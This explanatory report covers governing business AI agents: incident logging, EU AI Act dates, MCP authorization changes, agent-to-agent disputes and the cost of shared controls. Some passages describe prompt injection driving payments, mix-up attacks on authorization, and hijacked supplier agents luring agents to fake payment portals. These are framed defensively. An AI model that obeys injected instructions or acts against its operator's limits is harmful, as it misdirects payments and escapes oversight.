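The guidance's definition of an incident also affects what to record. An "SI control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security measures. Unauthorized financial transactions can qualify. The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so it doesn't count as this kind of incident. If the refund agent paid a stranger's card, the retailer would need a record of the text the agent had read to tell whether prompt injection caused the payment. The agencies also define near-misses, which a log of only completed payments would omit.

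The later practices include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. One difficulty is that much of the evidence would belong to somebody else. If another company's agent broke into the retailer's order system, the retailer would have its own access logs, but the other company would hold the record of what the agent had read and done beforehand.

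The EU AI Act imposes logging duties only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require the companies that supply or use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment was in force by 29 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates:

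| High-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that other EU laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |

Refunding a broken kettle isn't in any of these fields, so Article 12 probably won't apply to the refund agent, even in the retailer's Irish shop. An agent that screened job applicants for the same shop would probably fall under the employment category. When negotiators agreed the delay in May, Dumbris (2026) pointed out in *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved* that some other EU rules kept their original dates. One is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which applies to banks and other financial firms, so the retailer's payment provider may have to meet stricter requirements than the retailer.

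## Can the same controls work across suppliers and organisations?

The retailer may one day want to replace its AI company, payment provider or policy engine, and its invoice agent may soon have to deal with suppliers' agents. Shared standards help with both, but they cover some controls much better than others.

### What moves to another product?

If both policy engines support AuthZEN, the retailer can switch from one to the other and keep its agents' enforcement code. But developers will probably have to rewrite the £50 refund rule in the new engine's language and test it again.

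| Control | Shared standard | What the retailer may still have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens | OAuth and JWT | Custom details, such as how to describe a refund |
| Tool calls | MCP | Connections to products that use an older version |
| Policy requests | AuthZEN | Property names, and how to express "ask" |
| Policy rules | XACML, which newer engines such as Open Policy Agent don't use | The rules themselves |
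| Boundary definitions | None in general use | The file and its links to enforcement |
| Logs | OpenTelemetry for traces, still in development | Fields for authority, policy version and decision |

Translating a boundary definition doesn't guarantee that the new product will apply it, as Madatha found with coding products. After any move, the retailer should request a £380 refund in a test copy and confirm that the new product holds the request.

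Log formats are gradually converging. In a preview of the July 2026 version of MCP, the Agentic AI Foundation listed the protocol's own logging feature for deprecation and pointed developers to alternatives including OpenTelemetry. A deprecated feature still works, but developers should stop relying on it. Dropping MCP's logging leaves fewer formats to support, but a company that collects its records through it has to switch to another method.

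### Five versions of MCP in under two years

MCP is the clearest example of what an unfinished standard costs its users. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 with no rules for authorization, and every later version has changed them. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces the sequence, from which the work for existing users follows:

| Version | Change to authorization | Likely work for existing users |
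|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules; developers choose a method | None |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth | Replace home-made logins |
| June 2025 | Clients must say which server a token is for | Request and check tokens for each server |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves | Support it alongside the old way |
| July 2026 | The old way deprecated; clients must check who issued a response | Plan to drop the old way and add the check |

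Dynamic Client Registration, the old method, has a client sign up separately with each authorization server. Under the new method, the client publishes a description of itself at a web address and uses that address as its identifier.

The July check defends against mix-up attacks. Suppose the finance clerk's assistant uses one authorization server for contracts and another for courier bookings. If the courier's server is malicious, it might trick the assistant into sending it a login code that the contract service's server issued. A response can now name its issuer. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, clients must check that name when it is present, so the check offers no protection if a server leaves it out.

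The July version also removed sessions from the protocol. Before that, a company running several copies of a server had to send each client back to the same copy or let the copies share session data. Now any copy can handle any request. In a guide written before the release, the Agentic AI Foundation expected most servers that only look things up to need modest updates, and those that depend on sessions or run remotely to need a broader review. The retailer's `read_order` tool would be easy to update. A tool that kept a half-finished batch of supplier payments in a session would need redesigning, and the retailer would no longer need any special routing it had built for sessions.

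Early adopters could have avoided some of this work. All six of the July authorization changes apply ideas that OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, had used for years. A developer who already checked issuers and kept each server's credentials separate would have had little to change for them, but the end of sessions was harder to prepare for.

MCP's governance has changed too. In December 2025 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Until the July release, MCP had no formal policy for removing features, so a new version could break existing products without warning. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) explains that developers now get at least twelve months between a feature's deprecation and its removal. Dynamic Client Registration should therefore stay in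 the protocol until at least late July 2027, although Model Context Protocol (2026) confirms that a future version will remove it.

A notice period helps only those who act on it. Dhamsania argues that any server from MCP's first year probably relies on assumptions that the protocol has since abandoned. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the version history. The earlier survey that found many live servers without authentication doesn't show whether age was the reason. Clients also take time to catch up. On release day, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described support as still being rolled out across Anthropic's own products.

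Dhamsania recommends that companies with more than a handful of servers put a gateway in front of all of them to check identity. The gateway can reject a call without a valid token and raise an alert when a tool's description changes, even if the server behind it is out of date. The retailer would then have one main place to update. The 2025 versions of MCP use OAuth to standardize how callers prove who they are, so Dhamsania goes too far in writing that MCP never standardized this. The protocol still leaves each company to decide what a caller may do, such as how much it may refund.

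### Who writes the rules?

Responsibility for these standards is split among several bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, maintains OAuth and hosts the draft behind Enterprise-Managed Authorization. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit, publishes OpenID Connect and AuthZEN, and the Agentic AI Foundation looks after MCP. Software vendors influence all of them, because they supply engineers to write the standards and they decide when to build the standards into products. McCaffrey, for example, is both a Microsoft engineer and a core maintainer of MCP.

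The US government mainly coordinates. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a plan for agents that can act securely for their users and work with one another. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

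NIST's work on agents this year, some of it outside the initiative, includes:

- **January:** a request for information about securing agents, with replies due by 9 March
- **February:** the NCCoE's concept paper on agent identity
- **April:** listening sessions, announced earlier in the year, on what prevents finance, health care and education from adopting AI
- **August and October:** two blog posts on agent identity
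- **October:** the incident practices written with NSA and CISA
- **November:** a report on a May workshop about AI incidents, which drew more than 400 participants

None of these is binding, and none is a technical standard that a developer could build into a product. They may still matter to the retailer because, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes, NIST's frameworks often influence regulators and the contract terms large customers demand.

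The NIST centre that runs the initiative began the year as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices.

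The same report says the centre has stopped publishing its research, though that seems to apply mainly to its tests of AI systems, which Congress asked about in August. The centre co-wrote the October incident practices, and on 24 November it requested comments on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Even so, a company choosing software now can't count on the centre to settle which agent standards will last.

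### When the invoice agent meets a supplier's agent

The retailer orders 30 kettles at £13 each, and the supplier sends an invoice for £390. Two kettles arrive broken, so the delivery note records 28. The retailer's invoice agent reports the shortfall to the supplier's billing agent, which replies that it has agreed a credit of £26.

The supplier's agent means that £26 will come off the next order and the full £390 is due now. The retailer's agent deducts the £26 from this invoice, pays £364 and marks the invoice as settled. The payment is below the agent's £400 limit and matches the delivery note, so the retailer's policy check allows it. A month later, the supplier's system lists £26 as overdue and holds back the next delivery.

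Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, analyse this kind of failure in an August report for Australia's AI Safety Institute. They call its cause semantic divergence, which means that two agents use the same word with different meanings. They also distinguish three settings by the rules that the agents have in common:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent, as the retailer does with its refund and invoice agents.
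- **Federated governance:** several organisations accept a shared set of rules, as the retailer and its supplier could in their contract.
- **Open environments:** the agents have no shared rules, for instance when an unknown company's agent emails an invoice.

Their report is a framework based on published research and conversations with companies, and it doesn't test how well its controls work together. Cases like the kettle invoice also still seem rare. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but humans currently negotiate on the suppliers' side. Reid and colleagues expect such systems to be extended to have agents on both sides in the near term.

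Each company's identity provider can confirm the identity of that company's agent, but the other company has to decide whether to trust the provider. The retailer could keep a list of its suppliers' identity providers and their keys. This is manageable for a dozen suppliers, but with several hundred, the list will soon contain old keys and companies that the retailer no longer buys from.

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) argues that lists kept by hand don't scale across many organisations. It gives OpenID Federation as an example of an alternative, in which companies rely on a common authority called a trust anchor. A trade association acting as the trust anchor could sign a statement about each member's identity system. The supplier would publish its current keys in a signed file, and the retailer's software would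 check the chain of signatures back to the association. When the supplier changed the key for its agents' tokens, it would update the file, and the retailer wouldn't have to edit a list.

Someone still has to run the trust anchor and decide who qualifies. The OpenID Foundation expects larger organisations to set up their own anchors and smaller ones to adopt someone else's. It has an interest in recommending OpenID Federation, its own standard, but it acknowledges that the standard does not stop prompt injection or replace policy checks.

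A message from a verified agent can still be dangerous, because an attacker may have hijacked that agent. Reid and colleagues describe how malicious instructions can spread from one agent to another, including between companies. They cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that recorded 506 injection attempts in 72 hours. That figure doesn't show how often agents obeyed.

A hijacked billing agent could also send a link to a "new payment portal". If the invoice agent followed it, the conversation would move to a system outside both companies' controls. The retailer can prevent this by letting the agent connect only to approved services and treating any link from another company as plain text.

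The retailer's policy limits the payments its agent may make, and the supplier's policy limits the credits its agent may issue. Neither company can see or enforce the other's limits, and a mistake is harder to undo once the other company has acted on it.

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A commit-time check would have stopped the purchase. Without one, the company has to try to get out of the deal through the marketplace's dispute process.

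Both agents can send a structured summary of the terms before either commits, as Reid and colleagues recommend. For the kettles, the summary should include the amount due now and the balance afterwards. One agent would send £364 and the other £390, so software could detect the disagreement before any money moved. A field containing only "credit: £26" would match on both sides and hide the problem. A waiting period before the deal takes effect would give staff another chance to notice the disagreement.

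The companies could also find such differences before launch by running both agents on old invoices that included broken or missing goods. Neither company can do this properly alone. If the retailer built an imitation of the supplier's agent, for example, the imitation would probably reflect the retailer's understanding of "credit".

Both companies' logs can be accurate and still disagree. The retailer's log shows that the invoice agent received a credit and paid the rest of the invoice, while the supplier's log shows a credit for the next order and an underpaid invoice. To reconstruct the exchange, investigators need both logs and a way to match their entries, such as a transaction number that both agents record.

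Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign the records of its own agent's actions and that all parties be able to detect later changes. They note that a signature commits the company to its account of an action but doesn't prove that the action happened. Once a supplier has signed a record, it can't later produce a different version of what its agent wrote.

Responsibility for the error is unclear because both agents contributed to the misunderstanding, and each company can argue that its own agent acted correctly. Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how to interpret key terms and resolve disputes. The retailer's contract could define "credit", name a person at each company who can correct an invoice, and require deliveries to continue while a small sum is in dispute.

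Companies can't yet rely on NIST guidance to divide responsibility among model developers, deployers and users. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying those responsibilities as future work.

A contract doesn't help when an unknown agent emails an invoice. For open environments, Reid and colleagues say the most reliable approach is to assume that the other agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. The retailer could accept the invoice as a document and compare it with its purchase orders, but refuse to negotiate or change any bank details.

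### One platform or separate parts?

The retailer could buy most of its controls from one vendor, as part of a platform such as OpenAI's Frontier or Microsoft's Copilot Studio. That is usually the quicker way to start. Reid and colleagues note that companies can now buy agents without the expertise to build them, and that some vendors send engineers to adapt the agents to the customer's systems. A platform vendor can also handle much of the work when MCP changes again. These are strong reasons to buy for a retailer with two agents and no security engineers.

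The disadvantage appears when the retailer wants to leave the platform or a supplier uses a different one. Reid and colleagues warn that incompatible products from vendors such as Microsoft, AWS and Google could prevent companies from using common infrastructure. They also cite research that found identity systems vulnerable to vendor lock-in, where a customer keeps a product it would otherwise replace because switching is too difficult. No institution is clearly responsible for connecting the vendors' identity systems.

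With separate open components, the retailer could replace its policy engine without changing its identity provider or its logs. But its own staff would have to connect the parts and keep them up to date, and a gap between two components might go unnoticed because neither developer is responsible for it. Open-source software can also be hard to replace. If the retailer has written hundreds of rules in one engine's language, it would have to translate them for an engine that uses a different language, even with free access to the first engine's code.

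A small retailer can reasonably start with a platform if it keeps its own copies of whatever would be hardest to recreate. These include the agent register, plain-language boundary definitions, the audit log, and past refund requests with their correct decisions. Before signing, it should export a week of records and ask someone to reconstruct one refund without the vendor's software. It could also try a few of its rules in another policy engine. If either test fails, the retailer can ask for better export tools while it still has bargaining power.

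## Does shared infrastructure make each new deployment cheaper?

When the finance department starts work on the invoice agent, the retailer's refund agent already has an identity, a payment limit, an approval queue and an audit log. If finance can reuse them, its agent should need less work. Software vendors and consultancies use this argument to sell shared controls. Whether it holds for a company depends mostly on how many agents the company will deploy and how much they have in common.

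### Who makes the argument?

Frontier is OpenAI's platform for building, running and managing agents, including those from other suppliers. When it announced the platform in February, OpenAI (2026) argued that many agents fail because a company's data is scattered, its permissions are complex and "each integration becomes a one-off project". Adding another agent can then make the company's systems more complicated without helping much. Frontier connects agents to shared company data and gives each one its own identity, permissions and limits. OpenAI says this speeds up rollouts because companies no longer need a long integration cycle for every agent.

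This argument combines two kinds of saving. The retailer saves integration work if later agents can reuse its order system connection, and governance work if they can reuse the same policy check. A company could have either saving without the other, so even a proven speed-up from Frontier wouldn't show how much the shared controls contributed.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a measured speed-up in deployment. Its most striking figures are about what agents achieve after launch. For example, OpenAI reports that agents at one manufacturer cut production optimisation work from six weeks to one day, but it doesn't report how long those agents took to deploy.

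The consultancy BCG recommends one identity system, one register and common enforcement for all of a company's agent platforms. Developers would also get "golden paths", project templates with these controls already connected. A developer fills in a form, an automated process creates a working project, and the developer adapts it to the job. Bain, another consultancy, also recommends a central register and limits that the platform enforces. It argues that review boards and policy documents can't keep up with hundreds of agents that act thousands of times a day.

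All three companies have a commercial interest in this advice. OpenAI sells Frontier, and TechInformed reported that business customers provided roughly 40% of OpenAI's revenue in January and that its finance chief expected the share to approach 50% by the end of the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers*, 2026).

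BCG has a more direct link to Frontier. OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) names BCG, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini as partners under multi-year agreements to help customers deploy the platform. Each is building a team that OpenAI will certify. In its announcement, BCG (2026) quoted an executive who called such work a "significant and fast-growing share" of its business. Bain isn't a partner, but it advises companies on AI programmes. The argument may still be right, but these companies' estimates of the savings need outside evidence.

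### How many agents does it take?

Shared controls cost a lot before the first agent can use them, then save some work on each agent. Suppose a company deploys n agents over T years. Separate controls cost b per agent, or nb in total. A shared service costs F to set up and m a year to maintain. Each deployment also needs some work of its own, v, such as writing its boundary definition and connecting its tools. Sharing is cheaper when:

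nb > F + mT + nv

As long as b is larger than v, this is the same as:

n > (F + mT) / (b − v)

Here is an example with invented figures:

| Cost | Symbol | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the shared service | F | 600 person-days |
| Maintaining it | m | 90 person-days a year |
| Period | T | 2 years |
| Separate controls for one agent | b | 60 person-days |
| Remaining work for one agent with sharing | v | 15 person-days |

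The shared service takes 600 + (2 × 90) = 780 days of work, and each agent saves 45. Dividing 780 by 45 gives about 17.3, so sharing first reduces the total at the 18th deployment, when the company has spent 1,050 days instead of 1,080.

The retailer has only two agents. Separate controls for both would take 120 days, while a shared service of this size would take 810, so the retailer shouldn't build the shared service.

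Even a company with 18 agents may not save anything if the shared rules don't fit all of them. Suppose half the deployments need 40 extra days for exceptions, perhaps because an agent pays in a currency that the shared payment check can't handle. The average v rises from 15 to 35, and the average saving falls to 25 days. Sharing then doesn't break even until the 32nd deployment. By that point the company has spent 640 days on exceptions, more than it spent setting up the service.

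Other assumptions matter too. Each row below starts from the original example:

| Change | Sharing first pays off with |
|---|---|
| Each set of separate controls needs 5 days of upkeep a year | The 15th deployment |
| Each agent needs 5 days of retesting a year because shared rules change | The 23rd deployment |
| The company counts costs over five years | The 24th deployment |
| The company buys a platform that takes 40 days to set up and costs the equivalent of 20 days a year | The 2nd deployment |

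(The first two rows assume that every agent runs for the full two years.)

Over a longer period, the company must deploy more agents to break even because the service needs more upkeep, but it also has more time to deploy them. It needs 18 agents over two years, or nine a year, and 24 over five years, or about five a year. The service takes 90 days of upkeep a year and saves 45 days per agent, so a company that adds two agents a year or fewer never recovers the time spent on set-up.

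The last row is the most relevant to a small company. Bain observes that the major platforms now include identity, registers, gateways and monitoring as standard features, so for most organisations the decision is whose controls to adopt. With two agents, the bought platform would take the retailer 110 days in total, only 10 fewer than separate controls. A single 40-day exception would raise the total to 150 days, 30 more than separate controls. The retailer would also depend more on one supplier.

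The retailer can share infrastructure in stages. A register of two agents can be a spreadsheet, and one shared audit log may cost little more than two separate ones. The refund team could write its payment check as a separate program, with the £50 limit as a setting, so that finance could reuse it without much work. A general policy service can wait until there are enough agents to justify it. Bain similarly advises companies to start with fewer projects than they think they need, so that they build the controls.

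### 4,000 authorizations or eight approvals

Enterprise-Managed Authorization reduces the number of authorizations employees must make by letting a company control, through its identity provider, who may use each tool. If 500 employees each authorize an assistant to use eight tools, that makes 500 × 8 = 4,000 authorizations. With central control, an administrator approves the eight tools and writes rules for which groups of staff may use each one. Adding a ninth tool takes one more approval instead of 500 more authorizations.

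The saving in labour is proportionally much smaller than the drop from 4,000 authorizations to eight approvals. If each authorization takes a minute, all 4,000 take about 67 hours, or nine working days spread across the company. If a security officer spends a day reviewing each tool before approving it, the eight approvals take eight days, and someone also has to keep the groups up to date. The figure of 4,000 is also a maximum. If employees needed only three tools each, they would make 1,500 authorizations in total.

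Central approval may still be worthwhile because it lets the company control which tools its staff connect. Model Context Protocol also argues that most available tools stay switched off because individual authorization is burdensome. If so, central approval would let staff benefit from tools the company already has, though the paper gives no figures for this.

None of this makes the refund agent cheaper to deploy, because it has no consent screens to begin with.

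### Testing that finance can't reuse

To test the refund agent, the retailer needs realistic complaints, photographs of broken goods and the decision an experienced employee would make in each case. Finance can't use any of these to test whether the invoice agent detects a missing delivery or a duplicate bill. Finance has to collect its own cases, agree on the right answers and repeat the tests when the model or the instructions change.

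Evaluation may be most of the work on an agent. As a rule of thumb, Bain estimates that building an agent takes about 20% of the effort, evaluation 60% and monitoring 20%. Bain provides no data for this split, and a simple agent probably needs less evaluation than one that pays suppliers.

The split matters because a large reduction in the work on controls can be a small reduction in the work on the whole deployment. Suppose the invoice agent would take 300 person-days, including 60 for separate controls, and sharing reduces those 60 days to 15. The work on controls falls by 75%, but the total falls by only 15%, to 255 days. On Bain's estimate, evaluation alone would take 180 days, and even if sharing eliminated all the building work, the total would fall by only a fifth.

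Some of the evaluation work is reusable. The retailer can share the software that runs tests, records scores and compares versions. It could also reuse many of its refund cases if it put its chat agent on the telephone too. OpenAI's Presence, a product for customer service and internal work, similarly lets companies choose which policies, evaluations and escalation rules stay the same across channels.

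Unusual jobs take specialist work even on a ready-made product. *OpenAI Presence wants to make AI agents production-ready for businesses* (Kobsik, 2026) reports that when a job goes beyond the standard version of Presence, OpenAI's engineers help the customer choose workflows, connect systems, set guidelines and manage testing. Testing also continues after launch. OpenAI (2026) noted when it introduced Presence that agents must adapt as products, policies and users' behaviour change.

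Shared controls can increase the amount of testing a company has to do. If 20 agents rely on one payment rule, a change to that rule could affect all of them, so the company should retest all 20. If each agent had its own rule, the company could change the refund agent's rule and retest only that agent.

### Has anyone measured the saving?

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of deployment times at the same company before and after it started sharing controls. OpenAI, BCG, Bain and the data company Databricks all argue for shared controls, but none offers such a comparison.

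BCG comes closest to answering this question. It says that golden paths cut set-up from weeks to one day, and that teams ship compliant agents "on the order of 10x" faster. It doesn't say how many companies or projects this is based on, exactly how long set-up took before, or how it measured the change.

The tenfold figure also doesn't follow from the faster set-up. Suppose set-up takes 15 days of a project that lasts 60 working days. If a template cuts set-up to one day, the project takes 46 days, so the team delivers its agent about 1.3 times as fast. A tenfold improvement would require set-up to be at least nine-tenths of the project.

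BCG describes a biopharma company with hundreds of agents, where separate governance for each platform led to duplicated work, inconsistent standards and unclear costs. The company planned a 12-month move to shared controls and began with templates for its most important platforms, whose teams were initially the most resistant. BCG gives no deployment times before or after the change. The example is more useful on the cost of the move, because BCG identifies adoption as the hardest part and recommends training, incentives and an owner with authority over every platform. A company that budgets only for software will therefore underestimate F.

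Oswal and Cadeddu's estimate for the tenth agent has a different limitation, because it is based on reusable code, and writing code is only part of a deployment.

The largest set of figures comes from Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), which covers more than 20,000 of its customers between November 2024 and October 2025. Databricks found that companies using AI governance tools put over 12 times more AI projects into production, and those using evaluation tools put nearly six times more. Databricks concludes that governance is "the precondition" for deploying agents at scale.

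These figures count projects, so a difference in company size could produce them. Suppose a large company starts 120 AI projects and a small one starts 10, and both put a tenth of them into production. The large company would have 12 live projects and the small one would have one. If only the large company uses governance tools, Databricks' method would show a twelvefold difference, even though the tools had no effect on the success rate.

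Experience could have the same effect as size. A company with skilled engineers and well-organised data is likely both to launch more projects and to buy governance tools. Launching more agents could also lead companies to buy governance tools, because a company with 12 live agents has more to control than a company with none. Databricks doesn't report adjusting for any of this. The same companies may also use both governance and evaluation tools, so the two figures can't show how much either contributed.

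SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the comparison is with the average firm and that the results can't be statistically generalized to all businesses. Databricks also sells AI Gateway, a governance product. The sevenfold growth it reports in AI governance investment over nine months measures use of that product, not company spending.

Google Cloud found that internal software platforms are more common in larger organisations, which makes it more plausible that size explains part of Databricks' result. Puppet's *State of DevOps Report* (2026) also links mature platforms and governance to success with AI, but this is another correlation from a software vendor.

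A large company could run a better test by moving its departments to shared controls at different times, in random order. For each new agent, it would record the days spent on controls, integration, evaluation and waiting for approval. It would then compare departments that had moved with those that had not, because later agents may be quicker to deploy anyway as staff gain experience and models improve. The retailer is too small for such a test, but if it records how long the controls for its first two agents take, it can use those figures in the formula when somebody proposes a third.

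### What happened with software platforms?

Companies have shared software tools for much longer than they have shared controls for agents. An internal developer platform gives a company's programmers a common way to build, test and release software. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys people who work in technology about how such practices relate to performance. DORA (2024) found these differences between people who used a platform and people who didn't:

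| Measure | Difference with a platform |
|---|---|
| Individual productivity | 8% higher |
| Team performance | 10% higher |
| Organisational performance | 6% higher |
| Throughput, or how many changes reach users | 8% lower |
| Stability of changes | 14% lower |

The results were mixed. People were more productive and their teams performed better, but the teams delivered fewer changes and stability fell, so more of them failed or needed rework.

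DORA suggests that throughput fell because each change had to pass through more systems, and every handover can add a delay. It suggests that stability may have fallen because developers take more risks when a platform makes mistakes easy to reverse, or because the platform fails to catch bad changes. It also suggests that teams that already had unstable software may have been more likely to build a platform, in which case the platform didn't cause the instability. The same difficulty affects the positive results, since better-run companies may be more likely to invest in platforms.

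DORA also found that the platform's benefits appeared early, then declined, then recovered as the platform matured. A company that judged its shared agent controls after a few successful months could therefore be too optimistic, or might abandon them too early if it judged them during the decline.

A year later, 90% of organisations in the survey had a platform, so DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, examined the quality of platforms. Better platforms were associated with higher productivity and organisational performance, modestly higher throughput and slightly more instability. These results don't show that the 2024 problem with throughput has disappeared, because the earlier survey compared people with and without a platform, while the later one compared good platforms with poor ones.

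The 2025 survey also found that AI adoption had a strong positive effect on organisational performance where the internal platform was good, and a negligible effect where it was poor. This is weak evidence that shared controls make agents cheaper to deploy, because the survey covered people who use AI to develop software and didn't measure the cost of deploying a refund agent. In organisations with good platforms, greater use of AI was also associated with more friction at work. DORA thinks this may be partly because platforms stop people from using AI tools inappropriately, which the organisation may want.

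In 2024, throughput was 6% lower among people who had to use the platform for everything, and DORA advises companies to make their platforms attractive without necessarily making them compulsory. But a shared policy check has to be compulsory, because a team under pressure could skip an optional one.

A company can resolve this by requiring the check but leaving the tools for connecting to it optional. The retailer could require every payment to pass the check while letting each team choose how to build its agent. BCG recommends a similar arrangement, in which developers may ignore the templates but the company's systems block any agent that isn't registered.

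### Waiting for the central team

A shared service usually needs a central team, and departments may have to ask that team for every new limit or connection. DORA calls one version of this the "ticket-ops trap", in which the central team spends all its time on individual requests and so never builds the tools that would let departments make these changes themselves.

Delays can grow quickly as the team gets busier. In a simple standard model of a queue, requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, and the average time from request to answer is:

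W = 1 / (c − a)

Here c is the number of requests the team can handle in a week, and a is the number it receives. If the team can handle 10 and receives 8, the average request takes half a week. If it receives 9.5, which is less than a fifth more, the average request takes two weeks, or four times as long.

The cost formula leaves out time spent waiting in a queue because it counts only days of work. Suppose the invoice agent would save finance three days of work a week. During a two-week wait for a new payment limit, the retailer would lose six days of savings, even if the change takes the central team only an hour. Sharing infrastructure could therefore reduce the labour in each deployment and still delay the agent's launch.

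The best remedy is to keep routine requests out of the queue. If finance chooses a £400 limit and the common template allows up to £1,000, software can check the new boundary definition without the central team. The team then handles only exceptions, such as a request for a £4,000 limit. DORA's 2024 survey supports this approach, since productivity was 5% higher where platform users could work without relying on another team.

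Removing the central team altogether would probably be a mistake. According to BCG, the biggest source of friction in setting up shared controls is the lack of a central team with enough authority, because platform teams then each reinvent the same standards. DORA found that having a dedicated platform team made a negligible difference to individual productivity but was associated with a 6% gain in team productivity.

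The central team can also standardise too much. DORA uses the term "golden cage" for a rigid platform that ignores differences between teams, and its 2025 report warns that AI is changing too quickly for companies to standardise all their tools and methods. The retailer's payment limits may last for years, but a template built around one version of MCP could need replacing much sooner. If it does, the retailer will have to pay the set-up cost F again before savings have covered the first payment.

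### When one failure stops every agent

Suppose a company has 20 agents, each with its own policy check, and each check has a 2% chance of failing in Christmas week. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one check fails is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If all the agents use one shared check with the same 2% chance of failure, the company has only a 2% chance of any failure. But if the shared check fails, it affects all 20 agents.

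The average number of affected agents is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 in both cases, so the choice between them depends on how well the company copes when several agents stop together. Suppose its staff can do the work of up to three agents by hand. The chance that more than three fail during the week is about 0.06% with separate checks and 2% with the shared check. For this company, sharing makes minor disruption much less common but serious disruption about 33 times more likely.

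The example probably overstates the advantage of separate checks, because their failures are rarely independent. Teams copy one another's code, including its mistakes, and their agents may depend on the same model, cloud provider or connector. Bain points out that a company inherits any weakness in these outside components. If all 20 agents use a model that becomes unavailable, separate policy checks won't keep them running.

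A shared check can also be more reliable than the ones it replaces. A company that maintains one check instead of 20 can test it more thoroughly and run copies in several data centres. If this reduces the chance of failure from 2% to 0.5%, the average number of affected agents falls from 0.4 to 0.1, although a failure would still affect all 20.

Extra copies don't protect against a bad rule, because every copy will apply it. The company can reduce the damage by releasing each change to one agent first and checking the results before extending it to the others. When it finds a mistake, it can correct the shared rule once instead of searching 20 programs for it.

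The company also needs a plan for working without the shared service. Bain recommends that agents hand over to a simpler rule-based system, or to a person, when they can't work reliably. At the retailer, customer service staff could pay urgent refunds by hand, within the payment system's own limits. They would need access in advance and enough practice to do it quickly. The retailer can test this by switching off the shared check on a quiet morning and timing how long staff take to refund a £38 kettle.
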